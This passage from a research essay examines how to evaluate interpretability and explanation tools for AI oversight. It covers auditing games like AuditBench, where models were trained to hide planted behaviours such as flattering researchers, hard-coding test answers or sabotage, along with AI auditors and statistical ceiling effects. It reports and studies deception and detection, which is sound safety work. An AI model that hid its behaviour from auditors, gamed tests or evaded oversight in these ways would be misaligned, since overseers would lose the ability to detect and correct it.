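Measured against these bounds, the heatmap's gain of 10.6 points is at most about 42% of what was possible. Telling participants that the model was about 87% accurate, without any explanation, did slightly better, raising their accuracy to 74.6%. The heatmap may also have worked mainly by making people agree with the model more often, which even randomly highlighted words did. Participants who saw the heatmap agreed with the model 78.7% of the time. Someone who agreed that often, regardless of whether the model was right, would score about 71%,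 close to the 72.5% they achieved.

The beer experiment had less room for improvement, but a gain of 11 points was still possible. The published spreads imply that the effect of the highlights was between roughly −2.5 and +0.5 points, so they achieved very little of that gain. The tool therefore failed, at least if the benchmark really is near 100%. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answer tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, with little net effect. They also tested law-school admission questions, on which people alone had scored 67% in a pilot study. Explanations again made no significant difference, even though there was much more room for improvement.

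A low theoretical value would have justified dropping the task before recruiting anyone. If the theoretical value is high but the human-complementary value is low, people already use most of the information, perhaps because the AI's answer gives it to them. A behavioural value near zero counts strongly against the tool only if both of the other values are high and the trial was large enough to detect a gain.

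### Tools that read a model's internals

The paper's last application is an audit of a language model. Guo and colleagues trained one small model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test prompt, they picked one of the two at random and had it continue the text. The auditor had to decide whether the toxic model had written the continuation, and scored one point for each correct answer.

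The interpretability tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. A language model, Qwen3-14B, described each feature in a sentence or two. It also acted as the auditor, answering yes or no with and without the descriptions of one to five of the most important features. The behavioural value therefore measures how much the tool helps Qwen3-14B, and only a study with people could show whether it helps human overseers.

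In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman uses this audit to argue that vague calls for "concrete tasks" are not enough. "Detect whether a model was trained on toxic data" could describe many different tasks, depending on what the auditor sees, how common toxic training is, and how researchers score answers. She also argues that for the usual kinds of explanation, the upper limit on performance depends on the task and not on the method.

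That is right when the model is fixed and the overseer has all of its inputs, because those inputs determine the model's internal activity. Even a detailed view of its features then adds nothing for an ideal reasoner. But in the audit, the overseer doesn't know which model is running. The researchers assigned models at random, so the prompt contains no information about this, and R(X) is 50%, the same as the baseline. The evidence has to come from the continuation and the model's internal activity.

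This activity can contain evidence that the continuation lacks. Suppose the two models write identical text for 60% of prompts and clearly different text for the rest. An ideal auditor who saw only the text would be right on all of the 40% and, by guessing, on half of the 60%, or 70% in total. If a feature were active only in the toxic model, an ideal auditor who could also see that feature would score 100%, so the tool would add 30 points. Proposition 1 would not apply, because nobody can compute the feature's activity from the prompt and text without knowing which model wrote the text. The limit would then depend on which parts of the model the tool reads.

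The paper's algorithm calculates the benchmark by grouping similar inputs, but only within sets of cases that share the same output and a similar explanation. The estimated value of "the input" therefore includes anything that the output and explanation reveal. This estimate is still a sensible upper limit for an auditor with the tool, but it doesn't measure how much the tool adds. To measure that, researchers should compare R(prompt, text, features) with R(prompt, text).

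### Giving some people an ideal explanation

The rational benchmark describes what an ideal reasoner could achieve, which may be far more than any person could. An experiment can measure something closer to the human limit by giving one group an *oracle* explanation, which the researchers build from the right answers. If people do much better with the oracle explanation than with a real tool, a better tool might help. If the oracle explanation doesn't help either, the problem may be the format, the instructions or the task.

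Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, included such a group. They recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience, excluded one, and divided the others among seven conditions. Participants compared two models meant to detect buses and trains. The researchers had trained one on mislabelled images, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. After 32 training examples, participants judged which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images, and answered three questions about which model to deploy. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer.

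The explanations were saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a model. Two kinds came from real methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. The researchers drew the oracle's highlights by simple rules. If a model detected a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or some rectangular region if the image had no vehicle. If the model detected neither, its map highlighted another object. When both models gave the same answer, the more confident one had the brighter highlight. The difference between the two models' oracle maps always revealed the right answer for an image in the first task, but the oracle gave only general guidance in the second.

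| Explanation | Accuracy at choosing the better model | Accuracy at predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| GradCAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

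No explanation made a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. An ideal reasoner who knew the rules would have used the oracle to choose the right model for every image. Participants failed to use information in front of them, but nobody had told them the rules. One participant who had the oracle only during training thought that a model was looking for "long horizontal smears".

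The oracle seemed to help people understand the models. Of the 12 participants who saw it in either condition, 5 mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 1 of the 6 who saw no explanation. But in the blurring task, 5 of the 6 who saw no explanation noticed that blurring never changed a negative answer, compared with 4 of the 12 with the oracle and 3 of the 24 with real saliency maps. People who study a map for every image may miss a simple pattern across images.

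These results do not show that a perfect saliency map is useless, because each condition had only five to seven people. The gain from having the oracle throughout was 7.8 points in the first task (95% interval roughly −5 to +21) and 11.2 points in the second (roughly −5 to +27). These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every answer as independent although each person gave many. Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect very small improvements, but it could easily have missed large ones too.

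Bansal and colleagues used a related control, in which one author picked the most convincing phrases for and against each answer to set an upper limit on explanation quality. Participants preferred these explanations to machine-made ones but were not significantly more accurate with them. The study had about 100 people per condition, so it is better evidence that the method of choosing the highlights was not the main problem. Unlike the oracle, though, these explanations supported whatever the AI had recommended, including its mistakes.

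### Unknown payoffs, overfitting and private knowledge

The framework needs a payoff, and organisations often can't state one. In the version of the file-sending example with only 10 violations, the log's theoretical value was zero when every correct decision counted equally. Suppose instead that a missed violation loses five points and a wrongly refused request loses one. Approving everything then loses 50 points. Refusing only the 30 requests that send raw rows outside loses 32 points, 22 for the harmless requests among them and 10 for the two violations that get through, so the same log is now worth 18 points.

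Guo and colleagues reply that researchers can repeat the calculation over many payoffs and report the worst case. With two states, each payoff corresponds to a threshold, the probability of a violation above which it is better to refuse. If one source of information is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for every payoff. This test is useful for comparing tools, but the worst case over all thresholds is too strict for judging a task. In the original example with 40 violations, every type of request has a violation rate between 15% and 90%. At a threshold of 10%, even an ideal reasoner refuses everything, so the log cannot improve decisions and the worst-case value is zero. Researchers therefore still have to decide which thresholds are plausible.

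The benchmark can also overfit when the inputs are images or text. No two X-rays are identical, so a reasoner who learned from past cases could memorise the correct answer for each one and seem to score 100%. To prevent this, the researchers group similar inputs, learn the probabilities from one half of the data, and test them on the other half. Their algorithm picks the best-performing grouping among those whose scores on the two halves differ by less than a small tolerance, such as 0.01.

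This makes the benchmark more believable but less reliable as an upper limit, because people who see the original image may notice details that the grouping has erased. The paper therefore recommends that user studies show participants the simplified inputs, which would be odd for a radiologist and impossible in a re-analysis of old experiments. A crude grouping can also make a promising task look worthless, so when inputs are complex, a low theoretical value may only mean that the algorithm failed to find the possible gain. A high value is still good evidence that there is something to gain.

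Overseers may also know things that are not in the data. A doctor sees the patient as well as the X-ray, and a reviewer may remember that the company has just changed auditors. The human-complementary value therefore uses R(A, X), which includes people's own decisions among the signals, on the assumption that private knowledge eventually shows up in those decisions. This works to some extent, but a single yes or no can't convey everything a doctor knows. If the doctor's private knowledge becomes useful only in combination with an explanation, past decisions made without the explanation may not reflect it.

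Other objections concern what the payoff leaves out. Readers of Hullman's blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, pointed out that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably want to know the basis for an AI's advice, even if knowing it doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate. One imagined a loan officer who learns that an AI rejected an applicant because being transgender made their job less secure. The officer might rightly approve the loan, but if the payoff measured only repayment, the framework would count this as a worse decision. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where researchers have specified the wrong problem. The earlier version of the paper also acknowledges that the framework works poorly for some decisions, such as whether to invest in a highly unusual start-up, where past data may not predict the future well.

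## The view that AI auditors can stand in for human overseers

Guo and colleagues used a language model as the auditor when they tested whether descriptions of a model's internal features help an auditor. Other researchers now do the same on a much larger scale, giving an AI agent a tool and measuring how much more often it reaches the right conclusion with the tool than without it.

The main argument for using AI auditors in place of human overseers is practical. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) points out that people can't repeat the same audit once they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and experts are too scarce for statistically meaningful samples. An agent can start from the same state hundreds of times, with and without the tool, and remember nothing between runs, so studies of agents don't need the separate groups or separate sets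 of cases that studies of people do. Anthropic therefore calls agents "consistent, replicable proxies for human auditors".

Agents also do some of the real auditing; Anthropic, for example, used them in its assessment of Claude Opus 4 before release. If an agent will use the tool, the agent's gain is the estimand, and an experiment with agents measures it directly. It is much less clear that the agent's gain predicts what a human overseer would gain.

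### How an auditing game works

Most of these experiments are *auditing games*, in which auditors try to find a behaviour that someone deliberately planted in a model. A game has four steps:

1. One team trains a model to behave in some undesirable way, and usually also trains it not to admit this.
2. Auditors who don't know what the team planted receive the model, a set of tools and a limited budget of time or computation.
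3. The auditors question the model, examine it with the tools, and test their suspicions.
4. They report what they think the hidden behaviour is, and a judge compares the report with the truth.

Researchers test a tool by playing the game repeatedly with and without it and comparing the success rates. They know the right answer because the behaviour was planted, which they wouldn't in a real audit. The task is harder in one respect than approving or refusing an agent's request, because auditors have to come up with the right suspicion before they can check it.

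### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for such games. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One assistant gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code.

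The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method, which only showed them evasive answers to imitate, or a stronger one, which also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

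The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it named 10 possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted one. Each condition had 896 runs, 16 for each target.

Some tools were *black-box*, meaning they use only the target's text inputs and outputs. Text completion has the target continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling fixes the opening words of its reply. Each of these three also had a *scaffolded* version, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results at once. *White-box* tools read or change the target's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

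| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools therefore sent the target many different prompts, and none of them examined its internals. White-box tools helped on the easiest models, those trained on documents and only weakly trained to hide, where the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained more strongly to hide, they averaged 3 to 4 points worse than chat alone. These effects nearly cancel over all 56 models, but the honesty tool lowers the white-box average a lot. The published figures imply that the other four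 white-box tools averaged about 3 points better than chat alone.

In some cases the agent did much better with a white-box tool. One model argues against AI regulation when specific legislation comes up. When the model had been trained on documents and only weakly trained to hide this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. The p-value for this gap is about 0.016. However, Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and with 672 combinations of tool and model, a few such gaps could arise by chance. Two of the scaffolded black-box tools did better than the sparse autoencoder here, with 15 of 16.

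The averages are less certain than they look, because the many runs cover only 14 behaviours. The 22.5-point advantage of scaffolded text completion has a standard error of about 2 points, but that counts only chance variation between runs. The advantage also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two kinds of document-trained model, which implies about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. The tool has a model continue raw text, so it naturally suits models that learned their secret from raw text. On the conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

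### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the full agent, because running it for every small change to a tool would have been too expensive. In one test, Haiku received a tool's output in a single prompt and named 10 possible behaviours. In another, a stronger model that already knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, a mismatch called the *tool-to-agent gap*.

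One cause was that the agent underused the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it. The agent with the unscaffolded version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in document-trained models.

Tools also distracted the agent. When it could read summaries of automated test conversations, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used some of its questions to pursue suspicions taken from the summaries. In 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, it found that the target agreed with users who were wrong, but it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. The honesty tool often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

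Even when the agent looked at good evidence, it could draw the wrong conclusion. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A judge who knows the answer can easily see that these features are relevant, so a standalone test that relies on such a judge overstates how useful a tool is to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

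In the terms of the previous section, a standalone test measures something like the information in a tool's output, while the agent's gain is a behavioural value, so there is no reason to expect them to match. For example, *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, beat every other white-box method at uncovering secrets that models had learned to keep. The margin was sometimes small, such as 59% against 52% on one task, and the researchers reported the better of two prompts for each task. In AuditBench, oracles were among the best white-box tools, but on the easiest models they beat chat alone on only 8 of 14 behaviours.

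*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* gives a possible reason. In its tests of publicly released oracles, many answers were too vague to be wrong, and the oracles made up details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes were paraphrases of text near the activation, which an auditor could have read directly.

### Predicting natural behaviour

Planted behaviours are artificial, so *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. The paper's system, CHIVE, runs a model on prompts that come mostly from real users, looks for surprising responses, and has an agent edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, when Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min), it said in 26 of 30 attempts that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers up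 to about 10. The true maximum is 11. After the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors.

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. A predictor agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers kept only edits that changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

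Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a *natural-language autoencoder*. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description, so training rewards descriptions that preserve information.

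The table gives each predictor's *AUROC*, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
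| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor. Allowing more or fewer tool calls changed little, and the best setting tried with Opus raised its score by 0.004. A stronger model, Claude Fable 5, spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The tools also failed to help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B. The agent in AuditBench may have been too weak to use its tools well, but that explanation is less convincing here.

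The tools did affect the predictors' verdicts. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, usually towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the others. So the descriptions made Opus more likely to predict "no effect" without making it better at telling the two kinds of edit apart. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but in a sample of 479 edits that mattered, they explicitly stated the causal link for only three.

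Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the best achievable score is unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The room for improvement may therefore be smaller than the gap between 0.81 and 1. They also say the task has no practical use in itself, since anyone who can query the model can make the edit and see what happens. It is another proxy task, which they defend as a test for cases where no such check exists, such as finding out whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested.

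### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

A few months earlier, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had given natural-language autoencoders to agents in an auditing game, where the agents investigated a model with a planted objective. These agents found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without access to its training data.

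Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting a behaviour leaves unusual traces. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, an auditor can treat as suspicious any concept that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. When Gemma misread randomNum, by contrast, the cause was in the prompt. A tool that reported "parameter names" would reveal nothing odd, and the auditor would still have to work out that the names caused the mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that the narrow training they used may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems arise more diffusely.

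This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of experiment differ in the task as well as in the origin of the behaviour. In auditing games, agents look for what is wrong with a model, while in the CHIVE test they predict whether a particular edit would change a known behaviour. A tool might help agents form hypotheses without helping them choose between them. To separate these explanations, researchers could have agents predict the effects of edits on planted behaviours, or search for natural behaviours without being told what they are.

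Karvonen and colleagues doubt that such tools are most needed for suggesting hypotheses about behaviour that is already known. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used natural-language autoencoders to explain something a model did, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. One case was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English prompt in Russian because of badly translated training data. The test slightly favours guessing because people who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, but it still suggests that a study of how well a tool helps people generate ideas should include a comparison group that asks a language model for ideas instead.

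### Four human teams

People have played auditing games too. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known one, in which four teams investigated a model that secretly aimed to exploit errors in the system that had scored its answers during training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the teams found this objective.

This shows that people can win such a game, but it is very weak evidence about any particular tool. The evidence for a tool would be strongest if the three successful teams had it and the unsuccessful team didn't. Even then, if the tool made no difference, the team without it would have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. An exact test therefore gives p = 0.25, the lowest value possible with this result, however the tool was divided among the four teams. The result also couldn't isolate the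 tool's effect if the unsuccessful team lacked something else, such as the training data, or was less skilled.

Anthropic later gave the same model to its agents. A single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when a separate process combined the findings of many agents working in parallel. The human teams' success rate was higher, at 75%, but it is based on only four teams, and its 95% interval runs from about 19% to 99%. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on a new game.

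The company found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to the agents' success, but this doesn't show that people need the same tools. AuditBench, which used different target models, found that agents did best with black-box tools. In another game with human auditors, where some models deliberately underperformed on tests, Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify those models. The best tool evidently depends on the model and what is hidden in it, and there is little reason to assume that it is the same for every auditor.

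### When an agent's gain would predict a person's

An agent can be a useful stand-in for a person if tools that help agents more also help people more, even if the agent is a worse auditor. Whether this holds depends on where the gain comes from. For a tool to help, its output has to contain evidence of the hidden behaviour, and the auditor has to look at that evidence and draw the right conclusion. A test with agents can reveal whether the evidence is there, because that depends on the tool and the target, while the other two steps depend on the auditor.

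Suppose that a tool's output contains good evidence for 60% of models, none of which the auditor could have solved otherwise. An agent that consults the tool in a third of its runs, and interprets the evidence correctly half the time, gains

0.60 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.10

or 10 percentage points. A person who always consults the tool and is equally good at interpreting it would gain 30 points. AuditBench's agent ignored text completion in two thirds of its runs, so this kind of underestimate is realistic.

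The error can also go the other way. A tool that helps an agent by giving it a lot to read could be nearly useless to a busy reviewer. A large batch from one of AuditBench's scaffolded tools contains 100 replies of up to 128 tokens each, or perhaps 9,600 words in all. An agent can read that almost instantly, but a person would need about 40 minutes and would probably skim.

In the CHIVE test, the natural-language autoencoder's effect depended on which AI predictor used it. On the same claims and with the same interface, it lowered Gemini's score by 0.139 but left the scores of Opus and GPT-5.5 almost unchanged. If a tool's effect on one language model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another, it is hard to be confident that its effect on any of them predicts its effect on people.

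Sheshadri and colleagues designed their agent to work like a thoughtful human investigator, keeping a running log of observations and a list of hypotheses. But this similarity doesn't guarantee that a tool will help the agent and a human to a similar degree. Anthropic reports that some of its agents' failures resemble those of people, such as fixating on an early idea, but others, such as losing track during a long investigation, do not. The company acknowledges that this limits what the agents can show about which tools would help human auditors.

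To show that AI auditors can stand in for human overseers, researchers would have to give several tools to both people and agents, on the same target models, and compare how much each tool helped. A single tool wouldn't be enough, because people and agents could both benefit from it by coincidence. None of the experiments described here made this comparison. The human game and Anthropic's agents shared a target model, but only four teams played the game, once each, which is too few to give a usable estimate of how much any tool helped.

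Until someone makes that comparison, experiments with agents are best used to develop tools and choose which ones to test with people. They can show that a tool's output contains usable evidence or that a display misleads at least one kind of reader. If an agent fails with a tool, that is a weaker reason to reject the tool, especially if the agent hardly used it.

The auditor may be a person and an agent working together. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) paired a human with an auditing agent to examine five models. The pair identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This was a fairly easy test because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves. The relevant estimand for such a team is how much a tool improves the joint verdict, which could differ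 from how much it helps either member working alone. The agent might find evidence the person would have missed, or the person might reject a false lead the agent would have followed.

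## Ceiling effects and the choice of scale

An overseer, human or AI, who already gets 19 of 20 cases right can improve by at most one case, however good the tool is. Researchers call this limit on measurable improvement a *ceiling effect*. A *floor effect* hides differences between overseers when the task is too hard for all of them.

Liu and Wang (2020), in *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects*, reserve the term "ceiling" for scores that understate what a person can do, so a perfect score is not always a ceiling. A score of 20 is accurate as a measure of how often an overseer errs on these 20 invoices. It is a ceiling if we want to know how skilled the overseer is, or how they would handle harder invoices, because it shows only that their skill is above some level.

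### Why scores bunch together near a limit

Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, base their definition of a ceiling on how physicists add speeds: the closer an object is to the speed of light, the less speed it gains from the same push. Log-odds are a common way to model this for right-or-wrong decisions. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong, and they have no upper limit. A rise of 0.5 in log-odds raises accuracy from 50% to 62%, but only from 95% to 97%.

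Suppose overseers differ in skill as much as in the running example, where true scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points (about 0.38 in log-odds) around an average of 70%. The table shows roughly what happens if the same people judge easier cases.

| Average correct | SD of true scores | Standard error of a 20-case score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 points | 10 points | 0.4 |
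| 90% | 3.4 points | 6.7 points | 0.2 |
| 95% | 1.8 points | 4.9 points | 0.1 |

The measurement error shrinks near the top, but the real differences shrink faster, so reliability falls.

In a yes-or-no task the floor is usually 50%, the score from guessing. Near the floor, the random error in a person's score is largest, with a standard error of about 11 points over 20 cases, and real differences between people nearly vanish. In Lai and Tan's study, online workers scored 51.1% at detecting fake hotel reviews without help, so it would have been hard to tell good judges from bad ones by their unaided scores.

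### What ceilings do to statistical tests

Liu and Wang simulated studies with known true scores, then recorded every score above a ceiling as the ceiling value. When 20% of scores that follow a bell curve reach the ceiling, their variance falls from 1 to about 0.69. In one condition, two groups of 200 people truly differed by half a standard deviation, and 20% of the weaker group and 37% of the stronger one reached the ceiling. The expected difference in observed averages is then about 0.36 standard deviations instead of 0.5, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only 57.2% of the time. The difference divided by the spread was only 6% too small, because the spread had shrunk too. A t-test, which compares two averages, would therefore still detect the effect nearly as often, but the researcher would badly underestimate its size in points.

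A ceiling causes a worse problem when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. Liu and Wang simulated two groups with the same true average but made one group's scores 1.5 times as spread out. The ceiling lowered the wider group's observed average more. With 200 people per group and 20% of the narrower group at the ceiling, the t-test found a significant difference in 33.3% of simulated studies, when the rate should have been 5%. The rate was 36% for analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares several averages at once. A tool that helped careful readers and confused careless ones could widen the spread of scores and so look harmful, even if it left average skill unchanged. Deleting the scores at the ceiling, as some researchers do, raised the false-positive rates of the two tests to 93% and 96%.

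A ceiling can also make a wrong answer look more certain. In some of the simulations by Šimkovic and Träuble, the measured difference shrank towards zero as the ceiling or floor grew stronger, and its confidence interval narrowed. Equivalence tests, which check whether two groups are practically the same, then tended to give a positive result. So when nearly everyone scores close to 100%, a narrow interval around zero is poor evidence that a tool doesn't improve people's skill. Strong floors also hid real interactions in simulated two-factor designs, so a study with a strong floor could miss that a tool helps one experience group more than another.

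### One result on three scales

In one hypothetical study, tool A raises overseers' accuracy from 70% to 80%. In another, with different overseers and cases, tool B raises accuracy from 90% to 95%.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 10 | 5 |
| Share of errors removed | 33% | 50% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Tool A prevented 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and tool B prevented 50, so A did more good where it was used. But suppose a manager wants a tool for a new department whose reviewers score 70%. Tool B would raise their score to 75% if its effect is constant in percentage points, to 83% if it is constant in log-odds, and to 85% if it always removes half of the errors. Tool A is the better choice under the first assumption, and tool B is better under the other two. The manager can't tell from the two studies' percentages which assumption is right,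 and would have to test both tools with comparable reviewers on the same cases.

The same numbers could also describe one tool used by two groups, with novices going from 70% to 80% and experts from 90% to 95%. The tool then helps novices more in percentage points but experts more in log-odds. Statisticians call a difference in effects between groups an *interaction*, and the direction of this one depends on the scale.

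Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, simulated how often researchers would falsely find interactions of this type. Two characteristics, x and z, each raised the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and neither changed the other's effect on those log-odds. They then fitted a model that treats the probability as a straight-line function of x, z and their product. This model worked properly when the outcome occurred half of the time. When someone with average values of x and z had an 88% chance of a "yes", it produced far too many false positives, and larger samples made this worse because they gave a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Logistic regression, which works in log-odds, produced false positives at the correct rate.

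The mathematics shows where the extra interaction comes from. Write the log-odds as t = b₀ + b₁x + b₂z. For moderate values of t,

probability ≈ 1/2 + t/4 − t³/48

Cubing t produces a term in which x and z are multiplied together:

−(b₀b₁b₂ / 8) × xz

This term is zero when b₀ is zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. It is negative when b₀ is positive and both characteristics help. Then, if x is use of a tool and z is experience, the tool will seem to help experienced people less.

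Domingue and colleagues call these interactions spurious, and they are if the claim is about an underlying skill measured in log-odds. But the smaller gain in percentage points is real. If the two groups in the example have equal workloads and an employer can give the tool to only one, giving it to the novices would prevent more errors.

### Interactions that no change of scale can remove

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained which interactions depend on the scale. In his example, people try to remember something for 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the probability of a correct answer falls more in one condition than in the other. Whether forgetting is also faster in that condition depends on how the probability of a correct answer rises with the quality of the memory, which nobody observes directly. That relationship need not be linear. Loftus drew three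 possible curves for it, all of which flatten towards the top. On one curve, forgetting is faster in the condition with the larger fall, on another it is equally fast in both conditions, and on the third it is slower in the condition with the larger fall.

A *crossover interaction*, in which a tool helps one group and harms another, remains under any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order. Such a change can alter the size of a difference between two scores but not its direction. For example, if a tool takes novices from 70% to 80% and experts from 95% to 90%, it helps novices and harms experts on every such scale.

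Some other interactions are safe if the curve relating the underlying scale to scores only flattens towards the top, as the log-odds curve does between 50% and 100%. On such a curve, a higher-scoring group that gains more points must also gain more on the underlying scale. For example, if novices go from 70% to 75% and experts from 80% to 90%, the experts gain more in both points and log-odds (0.81 against 0.25). Interactions are suspect when the higher-scoring group gains fewer points, which is the common pattern.

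*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends Loftus's argument. It argues that in a study with two groups and two conditions, the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable. Here the three effects are the average effect of the tool, the average difference between experts and novices, and the interaction. The tool's average effect is the smallest in the crossover example. Novices gain 10 points and experts lose 5, so with equal numbers of each the average is a gain of 2.5 points. In log-odds, novices gain 0.54 and experts lose 0.75, so the average is a loss of 0.10. Whether the tool helps on average therefore depends on the scale, although the direction of its effect on each group does not.

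Changing the scale can reverse a result in real data too. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) describes a study of children's reading during first grade. Children in poverty fell further behind other children when researchers counted correct answers, but caught up when researchers used a statistical model to estimate ability from the same tests. The paper recommends checking an interaction on every plausible scale. Probabilities and log-odds generally lead to the same conclusion when all the probabilities are between about 0.2 and 0.8, but they can show interactions in opposite directions when only one group starts near 0 or 1.

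The experiment on education-based productivity gaps, described earlier, partly passes this check. The less educated participants gained more from the AI assistant than the more educated ones, both in points (34.6 against 23.4) and in log-odds (1.69 against 1.40). But the assistant removed almost the same share of failures in both groups, 69% for the less educated and 66% for the more educated. It is reasonable to claim that the less educated participants benefited more, but how much more depends heavily on the scale.

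Even an interaction that appears on every scale may be due to chance. According to von Hippel and Schuetze, about one in five interactions held up when large projects repeated published studies, compared with one in two average effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore stresses that interactions in particular need to be estimated with adequate precision.

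### Gains as a share of what was possible

Another way to compare groups with different starting points is to divide each gain by the largest gain that was possible. Physics teachers use this measure, *normalised gain*, to compare courses whose students begin with different knowledge:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (100% − score before)

Normalised gain is the share of errors removed, so it is 0.33 for tool A and 0.50 for tool B. Critics often say it favours groups that start with high accuracy. For example, a tool that doubled everyone's odds of a correct decision would have a normalised gain of 0.33 for people who start at 50% accuracy and 0.47 for people who start at 90%.

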